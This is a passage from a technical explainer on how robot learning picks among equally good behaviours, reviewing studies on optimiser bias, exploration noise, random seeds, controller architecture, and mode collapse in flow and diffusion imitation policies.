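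Their second system was a quadcopter (a drone with four rotors) that had to hover at one metre. Training used seven starts between 0.75 and 1.25 metres, and the test used five starts at 0.5 metres. After one second the drone was at 1.00, 1.02, 1.04, 0.88 and 0.50 metres. In the last case it was also falling at more than three metres per second, so the researchers' description of the results as near-perfect is too generous for this system.

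The failed run began a quarter of a metre to one side of the target. The run from the mirror-image position ended at 1.02 metres. The training starts and the cost function are symmetric between the two sides, so the difference probably comes from the network's random initial weights.

Another quadcopter test is harder to reconcile with the theory. The researchers trained a new controller from a few starting points and tested it at other horizontal distances from the target, up to 1.25 metres away. All five test runs ended within 0.2 metres of the target, although in three the drone was still moving at more than two metres per second. An uncontrolled quadcopter falls straight down, so falling cannot have taken it to those starting positions during training. The researchers conclude that nonlinear systems need a better measure of exploration than a list of visited states. One possible explanation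 is that a neural network, unlike the matrix K, shares weights between its responses to different states, so learning about one position changes its response to others.

### Learning in a closed loop

The controllers above observe the whole state, but a robot's sensors often miss part of it. For example, a single camera image shows where a cup is but not how fast it is moving. Ger and Barak (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of RNNs in Closed-Loop Environments*, studied this case with recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from one time step to the next. The task was to bring a mass on a line to rest at zero. Each network had 100 units, received only the mass's position as input, and output the force to apply during episodes of 50 steps.

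Two networks started training from the same initial weights. One learned in a closed loop, meaning that its forces moved the mass and so determined what it observed next. Policy gradient adjusted its weights. The other learned in an open loop, meaning that its outputs had no effect on its later inputs. It received random inputs and was trained by supervised learning to reproduce the outputs of a network that could already do the task.

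The closed-loop network first learned to push against the displacement. Without any memory, the motion of the mass depends on the two numbers

1 ± √σ

where σ is the force that the network applies per unit of displacement. If σ is 0.04, the network pushes the mass away from the target, and the displacement grows by a factor of 1.2 per step, or about 9,100-fold over an episode. If σ is −0.04, the mass swings back and forth, and its swings grow only about 2.7-fold. The error rises much faster on the positive side, so all the networks reached a small negative σ whatever value they began with. Values of σ do not tie, and in this respect the starting point made no lasting difference.

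Then progress stalled. Pushing back against the displacement alone cannot stop the swings, because the network must also respond to velocity, which it can only infer by remembering earlier positions. While it was learning to do so, a stronger push reduced the error early in the episode but made the swings grow later on. Ger and Barak show that reducing the early error and limiting the later swings pull the weights in nearly opposite directions, which explains why the network's behaviour zigzagged during this plateau. The plateau ended when the mass and network together became stable and the swings began to die away. In the final stage, the network learned to bring the mass to the target quickly and without oscillation.

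Episode length affected the path that training took. When the researchers trained several networks from the same initial weights, short episodes favoured early control over stability, while long episodes favoured stability. An engineer who shortens episodes to save computing time may therefore also change what the policy learns first.

The open-loop network at first got better at controlling the mass, then got sharply worse before recovering. Its training error, which measures how closely it copies the outputs, showed little sign of this. Over the whole of training, that error fell about tenfold, while the error in controlling the mass fell about ten-thousandfold. An engineer who relied on the training error to stop training partway could end up with a controller that makes the mass diverge.

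To compare the two networks, Ger and Barak approximated each one's behaviour as a force proportional to position plus a force proportional to velocity. The networks' coefficients followed very different paths during training but ended at similar values. This is unsurprising because the open-loop network was copying a controller that already solved the task. The experiment is strong evidence that closed-loop training changes the order in which a controller acquires its abilities, but weak evidence that it selects a different final controller. A penalty on force did change the final controller. Networks trained with the penalty went through the same stages but settled on gentler forces and let the mass oscillate for longer.

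The order of learning also mattered in a second task, in which networks moved a cursor to follow a target. The target's motion combined four frequencies, from 0.1 to 0.4 cycles per second. The closed-loop network learned them from slowest to fastest, and temporarily got worse at the first while learning the second. People who learned a similar task with mirror-reversed controls also took longer to master the faster frequencies, although this comparison uses only summary data from another study.

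### Other optimisers, more layers and real robots

Many engineers train policies with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of that weight's recent gradients. This changes which solution training reaches. In the two-weight example, the gradient for a is always twice the gradient for b, and the division makes their steps equal. Starting from (0, 0), the weights move along (1, 1) instead of (2, 1) and end at (⅓, ⅓). They still fit the training example perfectly, but they give an action of −⅓ instead of 0 for readings (1, −2).

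The LQR theorems assume plain gradient descent. Razin and colleagues trained the pendulum controller that way but used Adam for the quadcopter, so their theory applies even less directly to the quadcopter. Ger and Barak found that Adam removed the zigzags from the mass task and shortened the plateaus. Plateaus still appeared in the cursor task, where they used Adam throughout.

Extra layers change the bias in another way. Suppose a policy multiplies its input by a weight u and then by a weight v, so its overall response is u · v. If training takes infinitely small steps, an idealisation called gradient flow, u² − v² never changes. This quantity corresponds to a − 2b in the first example. The ReLU units with weights (2, 3) and (6, 1) computed the same function, but u² − v² is −5 for the first and 35 for the second, so gradient flow can never make their weights equal. *Training Linear Neural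 Networks* (2020) uses the corresponding property of deeper linear networks, which is that layers balanced at the start (u² = v² for two single weights) stay balanced throughout training.

Controllers with different weights can behave the same way. *Some remarks on gradient dominance and LQR policy optimization* (2025) considers LQR controllers built as linear networks with one hidden layer, in a setting where an optimal feedback matrix exists. From almost every starting point, gradient flow brings the product of the two layers to that matrix. Training could stop at a controller that responds optimally in some directions and not at all in others, but only from exceptional starting points. The starting point still affects how the feedback matrix is split between the two layers, but it has almost no effect on what the controller does, because only one behaviour is optimal for this objective.

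These results don't yet let engineers calculate which of several tied behaviours a real robot will learn. The theorems cover linear systems and linear controllers, and even the experiments with neural networks used exact gradients, obtained by differentiating through a known simulator. Reinforcement learning on robots usually estimates the gradient from trials in which the robot varies its actions at random, and that randomness can remove a tie. In the two-component system where the state stayed in place, random pushes along the second axis would move the state off the first axis, and training would then have to correct the response it had left at zero.

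## How exploration, seeds and architecture settle the choice

Reinforcement learning needs exploration, the random variation in a robot's actions, because training can only compare actions that the robot has tried. A number called the seed fixes this variation and all the other random choices in a training run, including the network's initial weights. Two runs with the same robot and reward but different seeds try different actions in a different order. If several behaviours earn the same reward, the two runs can learn different ones.

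### How chance breaks a tie

Suppose a policy only has to choose between the left hand and the right, and both always earn a reward of 1. It keeps a score for each hand and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of left = e^(left score) / (e^(left score) + e^(right score))

The left score minus the right score is the log-odds of using the left hand, which is 0 when the chances are 50/50. After each trial, the simplest policy gradient algorithm changes the scores to make the action just taken more likely, in proportion to its reward. If p is the probability of left and α is the step size, the log-odds change by

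+2α(1 − p) after a trial with the left hand

−2αp after a trial with the right hand

The robot uses its left hand with probability p and its right hand with probability 1 − p, so the two changes cancel on average. But each trial makes only one of them. If the robot starts at 50/50, the first trial raises the log-odds of whichever hand it used by α. If α is 0.1, the probability of using that hand again rises to 52.5%.

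| Probability of left | Change after using left | Change after using right | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +α | −α | 0 |
| 90% | +0.2α | −1.8α | 0 |
| 99% | +0.02α | −1.98α | 0 |

A policy that has drifted to 99% left-hand use chooses the right hand only about once in 100 trials. If training stops there, the policy appears to have settled on the left hand, but nothing in this example makes that preference permanent. With a constant step size, the policy would cross 50/50 repeatedly if training continued indefinitely. The preference an engineer sees therefore depends partly on when training stops.

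Most algorithms reduce this drift by subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, from the reward. If the baseline is exactly 1, trials with either hand leave the policy at 50/50. If the baseline is still an inaccurate 0.8 early in training, the first trial shifts the log-odds by 0.2α.

The example also leaves out that a robot has to learn how to use each hand. If it happens to use its left hand more at first, it gets more practice with that hand and may become better with it sooner. Using the left hand would then earn more reward, and training would reinforce it. This could make an accidental preference last much longer than it does in the example.

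### Noise favours forgiving solutions

Exploration can also push every run towards the same behaviour. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by two routes of 50 steps each. One route follows a ledge, where the random variation in the robot's actions gives it a 1% chance of a fatal slip at every step. Its chance of surviving all 50 steps is 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%. If reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, the ledge route earns 0.605 on average and the safe route earns 1, so training favours the safe route.

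The safe route can be worth more than the ledge route even if it is longer. With a discount factor of 0.99, the ledge route is worth 0.605 × 0.605, or 0.366, and a safe route of fewer than 100 steps is worth more than that.

Engineers often switch off exploration noise after training. In this example, the ledge is then as safe as the other route, but the policy still avoids it. The two behaviours would have scored equally without noise, but training with noise favoured the one that better tolerates deviations, much as an energy term favours the gait that uses less energy.

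### Different seeds, different strategies

In robot manipulation, the seed can determine which method a robot uses. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated arm on several assembly tasks without demonstrations. They used PPO, a common policy gradient algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. To help the robot find solutions, they started different training episodes with the hand far from the object, near it or already gripping it, and with the object close to its goal.

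These starting situations did not specify a method, and the reward formula was the same for every task. The robot learned to insert a drawer by flipping it repeatedly and then pushing it in, without gripping it firmly. To screw in a table leg, it picked the leg up, pressed it against the table to get a better grip, and then twisted it into the hole.

Policies trained with different seeds also used different methods to insert a peg into a hole. Some turned the peg the right way round by dropping it above the hole and grasping it again. This worked in simulation but often failed on the real robot, because it needs precise timing and an accurate gripper.

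Yin and colleagues therefore trained several policies with different seeds, added random noise to each policy's actions in simulation, and kept the policy that succeeded most often. The test works like the ledge example, because noise should hurt a method that depends on exact timing more than one that tolerates errors. They report that success under noise correlates well with success on the real robot, but give no figures.

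The real-robot results do not show how much the selection helped, because the researchers did not also run the rejected policies on the robot. The final peg policy, which a second round of training had taught to work from camera images, succeeded in 35 of 41 real-robot trials, but only nine of those successes came on the first try.

Noisy actions also reproduce only some of the differences between simulation and reality. Yin and colleagues found that turning the peg by pushing it against the back of the hole often failed on the real robot, because the simulator did not model contact accurately enough. So a policy that tolerates noisy actions could still depend on an error in the contact model.

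Earlier researchers struggled to train policies that worked across a whole workspace. In *How Much Do Unstated Problem Constraints Limit Deep Robotic Reinforcement Learning?*, Lewis, Moll and Kavraki (2019) trained a simulated arm to reach targets, with five runs for each version of the task. The arm learned much more easily when all the targets lay in a limited region than when they could be anywhere within its reach. Yin and colleagues have since trained policies that could screw in a table leg from starting positions across the whole workspace. But when a policy learns to work in only part of a workspace, the seed may also affect which part, and an average success rate over several runs would not show this.

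### Is it the seed or the test?

Robot trials are noisy too, so two policies can score differently even when neither is better. Cowling (2026), in *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, separated this noise from the variation between seeds, using a real low-cost arm that had to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. The policies learned from human demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, so the seed affected the order of the training data, the noise in training and, for policies trained from scratch, the initial weights.

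Cowling tested each policy on the same ten arrangements of the balls. When he tested the same trained policy twice, its score changed by an average of two successes out of ten. Across 12 such pairs of tests, 40 of 120 individual results changed, close to the 44 expected if each trial were an independent random draw. He estimated that two policies tested ten times each must differ by about six successes before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

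By this standard, neither ACT, which he trained from scratch, nor the large pretrained policy π0.5 differed clearly between seeds. The test could detect only large differences, so smaller ones may exist.

The seed had a clearer effect on SmolVLA, a smaller pretrained policy that takes camera images and a language instruction. These are the results of training it with four different seeds on the same 200 demonstrations.

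| SmolVLA policy | Trials in which the arm never started | Successes in all 10 trials | Successes when the arm started |
|---|---|---|---|
| First seed | 8 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| Second seed | 7 | 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Third seed | 4 | 4 | 4 of 6 |
| Fourth seed | 0 | 7 | 7 of 10 |

In the recordings, the seeds differed mainly in whether the arm moved at all, so the differences in success rate mostly don't reflect how well the robot handled the ball. Each demonstration began with a pause before the operator moved, and Cowling thinks some seeds made the policy reproduce that pause more strongly than others.

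Results with Diffusion Policy show why a single test can mislead. With 100 demonstrations, one seed succeeded in six of ten trials, while the other failed all ten in each of two tests, which looks like a real difference. With 200 demonstrations, the second seed succeeded seven times and the first three times. When Cowling retested the second seed six days later, it succeeded only twice.

### When one average covers several directions

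The form of a policy's output also affects which choices it can represent. Many reinforcement learning policies are Gaussian, meaning that the network computes a mean action for each observation and the robot samples its action from a bell curve around that mean. This works when the good actions are close together, but not when they lie in opposite directions.

*Diffusion Policy through Conditional Proximal Policy Optimization* (Liu, Yang and Chen, 2026) demonstrates the problem in a simulation where an agent has to reach any one of several symmetrically placed goals. The reward function penalises distance from the nearest goal and adds a bonus for reaching one. At some points, called saddle points, moving towards either of two opposite goals earns the same reward. Liu and colleagues trained a Gaussian policy with PPO and a diffusion policy with their own method, and compared the total reward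 from three such points.

| Starting point | Gaussian policy | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −41.80 | −11.94 |
| (2.5, 2.5) | −16.47 | 1.82 |
| (−2.5, 2.5) | −6.47 | 1.49 |

The Gaussian policy barely moved. According to Liu and colleagues, this is because the pulls towards opposite goals average out. A trial that goes right pulls the mean action to the right, a trial that goes left pulls it to the left, and the mean stays near zero. (Imitation learning can produce the same averaging when demonstrations disagree.)

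Averaging is probably not the whole explanation. If the mean moved slightly to the right by chance, the agent would tend to get closer to the right-hand goal, and the next updates should push the mean further right. One possible reason this did not happen is that the same network also controls the agent at nearby positions. The agent should go right when it is just to the right of the saddle point and left when it is just to the left. If the network's output changes smoothly with position, it has to pass through zero in between.

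A diffusion policy turns random noise into an action in several steps, so different noise can lead to different directions. Liu and colleagues' training method preserves those directions. It first draws an action from the current policy and then learns a Gaussian correction that depends on that action. The correction can move a leftward action further left and a rightward action further right, so the two no longer share a single mean. The diffusion policy then learns to reproduce the corrected actions.

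Training a Gaussian policy fixes one mean direction for each position, while the diffusion policy can leave the direction undetermined until the robot acts.

This advantage matters less when only one action is best. The diffusion policy earned a higher average reward than PPO on seven of eight standard simulated tasks, but most of the gaps were small, and PPO did better on one of the two humanoid robots. These results do not show how much of the improvement came from keeping several directions open.

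### One controller or many

How a controller divides its work can determine how many behaviours are available to it. In *Learning to crawl*, Gagliardi and Seminara (2025) studied this with a simulated crawler, a line of suckers joined by springs. A wave of contraction runs along the body automatically, and the controller only decides which suckers stick to the ground. It senses whether each spring is stretched or compressed, and is rewarded for the crawler's forward speed and penalised for moving backward.

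The controllers used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation. Gagliardi and Seminara compared several designs. In one, all the suckers share a single table and so follow the same rules. In another, each sucker has its own table. In the others, one or more control centres each decide for a group of suckers at once.

For a crawler with 12 suckers, the number of possible policies follows from the sizes of the tables.

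| Design | Table entries in total | Possible policies |
|---|---|---|
| One table shared by all suckers | 16 | 2⁸, or 256 |
| A separate table for each sucker | 88 | 2⁴⁴, or about 18 trillion |
| Two control centres with their own tables | 4,096 | 2³⁸⁴ |
| One control centre | 8,388,608 | 2²⁴⁵⁷⁶ |

The shared table almost always led to the same policy, in which a sucker sticks when all the springs attached to it force it backward. With 15 or more suckers, every training run produced this policy. With fewer suckers, training produced a few different policies. Under the single control centre, many different policies moved the crawler at similar speeds.

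The evidence for this variety comes mostly from continuing a training run after it had stopped improving. Gagliardi and Seminara ran 500 extra episodes and stored the policy after each one. These policies show how many near-equal solutions lie around the point where training stopped, but not how often fresh runs would find each one. They also used stronger exploration for the single control centre, which affects how many policies it visits. Some of those policies may differ only in situations that the crawler rarely meets.

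The shared table was predictable, but it produced the slowest crawling of the learned designs. Separate tables were faster but hard to train, because each sucker's reward depended on what all the others were doing. Training them did not converge with more than 15 suckers. A single control centre was fastest with 10 or 12 suckers and handled sucker failures better. Two centres did almost as well with 12 suckers and used about one two-thousandth as many table entries.

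### Exploring with hundreds of muscles

Simulated bodies with muscles have far more redundancy than most robots, which makes exploration harder. The usual method adds independent random noise to each muscle's command. Suppose eight equally strong muscles bend a joint and eight straighten it, and the noise typically changes each muscle's pull by 0.1 units. If all the bending muscles pull harder and all the straightening muscles relax by that amount, the turning force on the joint changes by 1.6 units. With independent noise, most of the changes cancel and the total change is typically only 0.4 units. Muscles also respond gradually to commands, so rapid random changes partly cancel over time.

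The policy can therefore try a huge number of muscle patterns without trying many different movements. Lee, Lee and Ahn (2026), in *Lambda-Hold Control*, address this by changing what the policy controls. Their simulated body has 90 muscles and 21 degrees of freedom. Instead of setting how strongly to excite each muscle, the policy sets a threshold length, λ, and a rule modelled on the stretch reflex does the rest:

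excitation = 50 · (length − λ) + 0.1 · (speed of stretching)

The speed term is zero when the muscle is shortening, and the rule limits the result to between 0 and 1. Lengths are relative to the length at which the muscle works best. If the threshold λ is 0.99, a muscle held still at length 1.00 receives an excitation of 0.5. At 1.01 it receives 1, and at 0.98 it receives 0. Turning a joint stretches several muscles together, so the rule excites them together. The muscles therefore respond in a coordinated way even if the policy varies each threshold independently.

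The policy also keeps each set of thresholds for longer than one 0.01-second simulation step. When Lee and colleagues had it choose new thresholds at a fixed interval, stride time tended to settle at a multiple of that interval. They therefore made the policy choose when a foot touched or left the ground, with one extra decision in between. A designer who fixes the control interval to save computing time may thus influence the robot's stride unintentionally.

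Lee and colleagues trained the body to sprint by rewarding forward speed and penalising sideways speed. The reward had no term for energy or symmetry, and the policy was given no human movement to imitate. They report that a human-like sprint emerged within about an hour of training on one workstation, and that the body explored a wider range of joint positions sooner than when the policy controlled excitation directly. The reward did not distinguish between muscle patterns that produced the same speed, so the reflex rule and the timing of decisions probably helped determine which pattern emerged. The evidence covers only one simulated body and one task.

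Lee and colleagues wanted exploration to move the joints more. In *Burden, Bounty, or Bliss?*, Kong and Oishi (2026) work with a body that has 700 muscles and instead direct exploration into muscle changes that barely affect the forces on the body. For example, if two equally strong muscles pull a joint in opposite directions, exciting both by the same extra amount leaves the turning force unchanged. This is a null-space motion like that of the spare joint, but in muscle commands.

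To find these directions, the method estimates how a small change in each muscle's excitation would affect the forces over the next 0.02-second control step. It then takes a random change and removes the part that would noticeably alter those forces. It works on one group of muscles at a time, such as those in the left leg, and continues each change for three steps, recalculating the null space at every step. Because excitation cannot fall below zero, muscles that are almost inactive can only become more active.

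The two approaches suit different tasks. A body learning to sprint from scratch has to discover a movement, whereas Kong and Oishi's policies imitate recorded human motion and need to find muscle commands that produce it. Ordinary noise can easily make the body they control fall, while null-space exploration lets them try different muscle patterns with less disturbance to the movement. These patterns are equivalent only briefly, because tensing opposing muscles stiffens a joint and can change how it responds to a later push.

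Kong and Oishi combined null-space exploration with a method that adjusts the recorded motions to make them easier for muscles to reproduce. The combination learned to imitate all 24 motion-capture clips. It reached the full length of the clips with half as much training data as the baseline, and its error in joint position was 44% lower. These figures measure both methods together, so they do not show how much the exploration contributed.

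## How imitation learning turns several demonstrated ways into one action

A robot that learns by behaviour cloning does not have to explore, because people have already shown it what works. But they may have shown it more than one way to do the task. Suppose it has to drive past a post in the middle of a corridor. An action of +1 takes it to the right of the post, −1 takes it to the left, and anything near 0 may drive it into the post. From the same starting point, 70% of the demonstrators pass on the right and 30% on the left.

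A regression policy outputs one action per observation, so it cannot reproduce both. Its training usually minimises the squared error, which for an action a averages

0.7(a − 1)² + 0.3(a + 1)²

Some engineers minimise the absolute error instead:

0.7|a − 1| + 0.3|a + 1|

| Action | Average squared error | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2.80 | 1.40 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
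| +1 | 1.20 | 0.60 |

Squared error is lowest at the mean of the demonstrated actions, 0.4, which may make the robot hit the post even though no demonstrator did. Absolute error is lowest at the median, +1, which is the action most demonstrators took.

The median is not always safe either. If the demonstrators split evenly, every action from −1 to +1 has an average absolute error of 1, so the objective does not rule out steering into the post. If an action consists of several numbers, minimising absolute error gives the median of each one separately. For three equally common actions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), the result is (0, 0), which nobody demonstrated.

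*Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) uses absolute error to train vision-language-action models, which are large policies that turn camera images and a language instruction into robot actions. The paper suggests that learning the median action may smooth out noise in the demonstrations but may work poorly where several actions are valid. Its demonstrations followed one consistent strategy per task, so they do not test that case.

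### How a flow policy can keep both ways

Diffusion policies are a type of generative policy, which computes an action from the observation and a random vector called the starting noise. Another common type uses flow matching, which trains a network to move a point from noise to a demonstrated action.

For each training example, the algorithm takes a demonstrated action a, draws noise z from a bell curve around zero, picks a time t between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

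point = t · a + (1 − t) · z

A point starts as pure noise z at t = 0 and moves in a straight line, with velocity a − z, to the demonstrated action a at t = 1. The network receives the observation, the point and the time, and training minimises the squared error between its output and a − z. To act, the policy draws new noise and moves it in small steps at the velocity the network outputs, until t reaches 1.

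The squared error still causes averaging. In the corridor, a point at 0.25 halfway through could be moving from −0.5 to +1, with velocity 1.5, or from 1.5 to −1, with velocity −2.5. The network can output only one velocity there, so it learns the average. The first case accounts for about 86% of the training examples that pass through this point, which makes the average about 0.96.

However, the average depends on the point's position, which becomes more informative about the action as t increases. The next table gives, for each of two points, the average demonstrated action among the training examples that pass through it.

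| Time t | Point at −0.5 | Point at +0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | −0.52 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The learned velocity always points towards this average. At first every point heads for 0.4, but the paths then separate. Since paths on a line cannot cross, the lowest 30% of noise values end at −1 and the rest at +1, with the boundary at about −0.52. A network that learned the velocities perfectly would steer the robot to the left of the post in 30% of draws. Jia, An and colleagues (2026) point out in *MARS Policy* that the variety comes entirely from the starting noise, because everything after the draw is deterministic.

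The policy also needs enough steps to reproduce both ways. If it takes a single full-length step from noise z, it reaches z + (0.4 − z) = 0.4, the mean, whatever z was. The same network can produce both ways if it takes many steps. *VFP* (2025) reports that plain flow matching learned the mean of the demonstrated paths in an obstacle-avoidance task, and adds a variable that selects the path explicitly. Either too few steps or a poorly learned velocity would produce this averaging.

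Diffusion policies work similarly. Training mixes the demonstrated action with noise ε,

noisy action = √ᾱ · a + √(1 − ᾱ) · ε

and the network learns to predict ε, again by minimising squared error. The number ᾱ sets how much of the action remains. At 0.64, for example, the mixture is 0.8a + 0.6ε. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes part of the predicted noise at each step. Some versions also add a little fresh noise along the way.

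### Testing flow against regression

Researchers often credited the success of generative policies to their ability to represent several ways of doing a task. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation on 28 benchmarks, using the same network architectures for flow and regression. For regression, they set the network's noise and time inputs to zero and trained it to output the action directly. The benchmarks included tasks with images and 3D point clouds, and a set of 130 language-instructed tasks for which they fine-tuned the large pretrained policy π0.

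Flow beat regression by more than 5% on only a handful of tasks, mostly ones that need high precision, such as Tool-Hang, in which a simulated arm has to position and insert parts accurately. Architecture made more difference than the choice between flow and regression.

Pan and colleagues then looked for separate behaviour modes directly. They held the observation fixed, drew many samples of starting noise and compared the resulting actions. They deliberately chose ambiguous situations:

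- In Push-T, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target, it stood on the block's axis of symmetry and could go either way round.
- In Kitchen, it could start with any of several subtasks.
- In Tool-Hang, it was about to insert a part, a moment at which the demonstrators had paused for different lengths of time.

In each task the actions formed a single cluster, and in Push-T every sampled path went to the same side. The researchers judged the clusters in the other two tasks from two-dimensional projections, which can distort distances, so Push-T is the clearest case.

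They also ran the flow policies with the starting noise set to zero, with random starting noise, and with the actions from 64 noise samples averaged.

| How the policy ran | Success on Push-T | Success on Kitchen | Success on Tool-Hang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero noise | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Random noise | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Averaged actions | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.76 |

If a policy sometimes passed the post on the left and sometimes on the right, averaging its actions would steer the robot towards the post. Averaging lowered performance by only two to four points, which suggests that the averaged actions were rarely opposites. The test is less sensitive to choices that last only a moment, because if an averaged action moves the robot slightly off the axis of symmetry, the next observation may favour one side and the robot can still succeed.

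In a third test, Pan and colleagues removed disagreement from the data. They ran a trained flow policy with zero noise, so it always gave the same action for the same observation, and used its successful episodes as new demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | Flow | Regression | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From people | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.20 |
| From the deterministic policy | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.08 |

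Flow still did better, so disagreement among demonstrators cannot fully explain its advantage. But the advantage shrank by more than half, and Pan and colleagues accept that the human data may contain some hidden variety. Alternatively, the advantage may have shrunk because a network's actions are easier for a regression policy to learn than even a consistent person's.

### A policy with two steps and no choice

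Pan and colleagues attribute flow's advantage to a combination of two things. Flow computes the action in several steps, each with its own training target, and it adds noise during training. To test this, they built a policy with only two steps:

1. The network estimates the action from the observation alone.
2. The same network receives the observation and 0.9 times the first estimate, and outputs a refined action.

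In training for the second step, the network receives 0.9a + 0.1z, where a is the demonstrated action and z is noise, and learns to recover a. The finished policy uses no noise, so it always gives the same action for the same observation.

On Tool-Hang, the two-step policy succeeded 80% of the time, averaged over three architectures. Its success rate fell to 42% without a training target for the first step, and to 54% either without training noise or with noise but only one step. On a set of long language-instructed tasks, the two-step policy succeeded in 82.2% of trials, flow in 81.6% and regression in 78.0%. The two-step policy thus performed about as well as flow, although unlike flow it cannot represent two ways to act on the same observation.

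The corridor example shows how the second step could help when demonstrators disagree. The first step estimates 0.4, so the second receives 0.36. In training, its inputs cluster around 0.9 and −0.9, and 0.36 is closer to 0.9, so an ideal second step outputs +1. The robot would follow the majority instead of hitting the post. If the demonstrators split evenly, however, the first estimate is 0, and the second step receives an input equally far from both clusters. A real network would also have seen almost no inputs near 0.36 in training, so its output there is hard to predict.

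Training a regression policy with absolute error, so that it predicts the median action instead of the mean, gave mixed results. On Tool-Hang, the change raised average success from 37% to 65% with one architecture and from 25% to 33% with another, but lowered it from 59% to 55% with a third. On the long language-instructed tasks, it lowered success from 78.0% to 62.4%. These results do not show that the median is generally a safer choice, although Pan and colleagues think it captures the demonstrators' behaviour better.

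### One recorded action per situation

Pan and colleagues suggest that their policies lacked separate modes because the data were sparse. Two demonstrators almost never act from exactly the same camera image and joint angles. If one started two millimetres to the right of the other and passed the post on the right, while the other passed it on the left, a policy can fit both demonstrations by switching sides somewhere within those two millimetres. It then has one action for each observation, and the exact starting position determines which side it takes.

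The Kitchen results fit this explanation. The demonstrators completed the subtasks in different orders, and Pan and colleagues counted the orders each policy used in 1,000 runs. The regression policy showed about as much variety as the flow policy, even though it was deterministic. Its variety came from differences in the situations the robot encountered.

Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, 2026) tested the effect of sparse data more directly. They invented a task in which each observation had 16 numbers and valid actions fell into four separate ranges, then trained diffusion policies on 1,000 examples. When each example had its own observation, the policy's actions at any training observation all fell in one range, however often they sampled it. When the 1,000 examples covered ten observations, with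 100 actions each, the policy used all four ranges about equally.

Sparse data also hurt accuracy. The policy trained on one action per observation gave fewer than 15 valid actions in 1,000 draws at 58% of the new observations tested. The policies trained on 10 or 100 actions per observation did so at under 1%.

More data can also solve the problem. With 100,000 examples, the policy trained on one action per observation matched the others because it had learned to combine evidence from neighbouring observations.

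The researchers then trained policies to unload boxes from a truck in a two-dimensional simulation. The demonstrator was a planning program, so they could have it produce ten different plans from the same state. In one example state, ten samples from the resulting policy reached three of the four possible grasps, while ten samples from a policy trained on ordinary recordings all used the same grasp. Collecting data this way took about 30 times as much computing as making ordinary recordings.

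The policies in the invented task mostly reproduced recorded actions. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (2025) similarly describes a robot's diffusion policy as essentially a lookup table from images to demonstrated action sequences. Pan and colleagues dispute this for precise tasks. On Tool-Hang, a policy that combined the recorded actions from the five most similar situations succeeded 12% of the time, far less often than flow or regression policies.

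### Losing a way that the data contain

Policies also lose modes when the data contain both ways equally often, so sparse data cannot be the whole explanation. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, trained diffusion policies on Push-T with the block turned 180 degrees from its target, so that pushing it clockwise or anticlockwise worked equally well. They paired every demonstration in a training batch with its mirror image. They trained ten policies with different seeds and ran each 50 times from the same starting situation.

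On average, a policy pushed the block in its preferred direction in 97.6% of runs, and eight of the ten policies never used the other direction. The study lists the Push-T demonstrations as split 43% to 57%. This is hard to reconcile with exact mirroring, but the imbalance is too small to explain the result. The preferred direction also varied with the seed, so the geometry of the task did not determine it.

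To test whether the diffusion method itself was the problem, Zhang and colleagues calculated the ideal network output directly from the demonstrated actions for one observation. With the same number of steps as the trained policies, this calculation produced both directions about equally often, so the method could keep both even though the trained networks had not learned to. From 256 samples of starting noise, the calculation produced actions closest to 174 different demonstrated sequences. The trained networks, given the same noise, covered only 2.6 sequences on average.

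Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to one action to the random pairing of actions and noise during training. At high noise levels, a clockwise and an anticlockwise action can produce almost the same noisy input, so the network learns to output something in between. As the noise decreases, the network's output has to split into the two directions. If the network responds too weakly to differences in its input, the split comes too late, and a small accidental bias sends nearly every sample the same way.

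Moving the noisy input from the centre of one direction to the centre of the other changed the predicted action by 4.29 in the ideal calculation but by only 0.24 in the trained networks.

The remedy changes only how actions are paired with noise. For each training batch, the algorithm draws as many noise vectors as actions and pairs them to minimize the total distance between them. If a batch contains the actions +1 and −1 and the noise values 0.3 and −0.8, it pairs +1 with 0.3 and −1 with −0.8, for a total distance of 0.9. The other pairing would give 3.1. The starting noise now carries information about the action, and the response on Push-T rises to 1.93.

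The researchers compared the two kinds of training on five simulated tasks and two real tasks with a humanoid robot. They scored Push-T by the share of the target that the block covers, and the other tasks by success rate.

| Task | Ways | Use of the most common way, random pairing | Use of the most common way, matched noise | Score, random pairing | Score, matched noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
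| Push-T | 2 | 97.6% | 65.0% | 95.2% | 95.4% |
| Stack blocks | 2 | 96.7% | 80.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |
| Place bread | 2 | 95.6% | 66.7% | 100% | 97.8% |
| Fruit to plate (real) | 2 | 100% | 50% | 75% | 60% |
| Can to bin (real) | 2 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Place shoe | 4 | 37.8% | 29.7% | 100% | 93.3% |
| Rotate QR code | 4 | 57.8% | 44.4% | 86.7% | 73.3% |

In both four-way tasks, random pairing eliminated one of the ways entirely, and matched noise restored it. The real-robot figures come from one trained policy of each kind and at most 20 trials, so they are much less certain than those for Push-T.

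The results depend on when training switches to matched noise. When Zhang and colleagues matched the noise from the beginning, coverage on Push-T was only 90.3%. When they switched at epoch 100 instead of epoch 50 (an epoch is one pass through the data), the preferred direction's share rose from 65% to 77%. They therefore switch once the policy scores at least 60%, as long as it still uses every demonstrated way.

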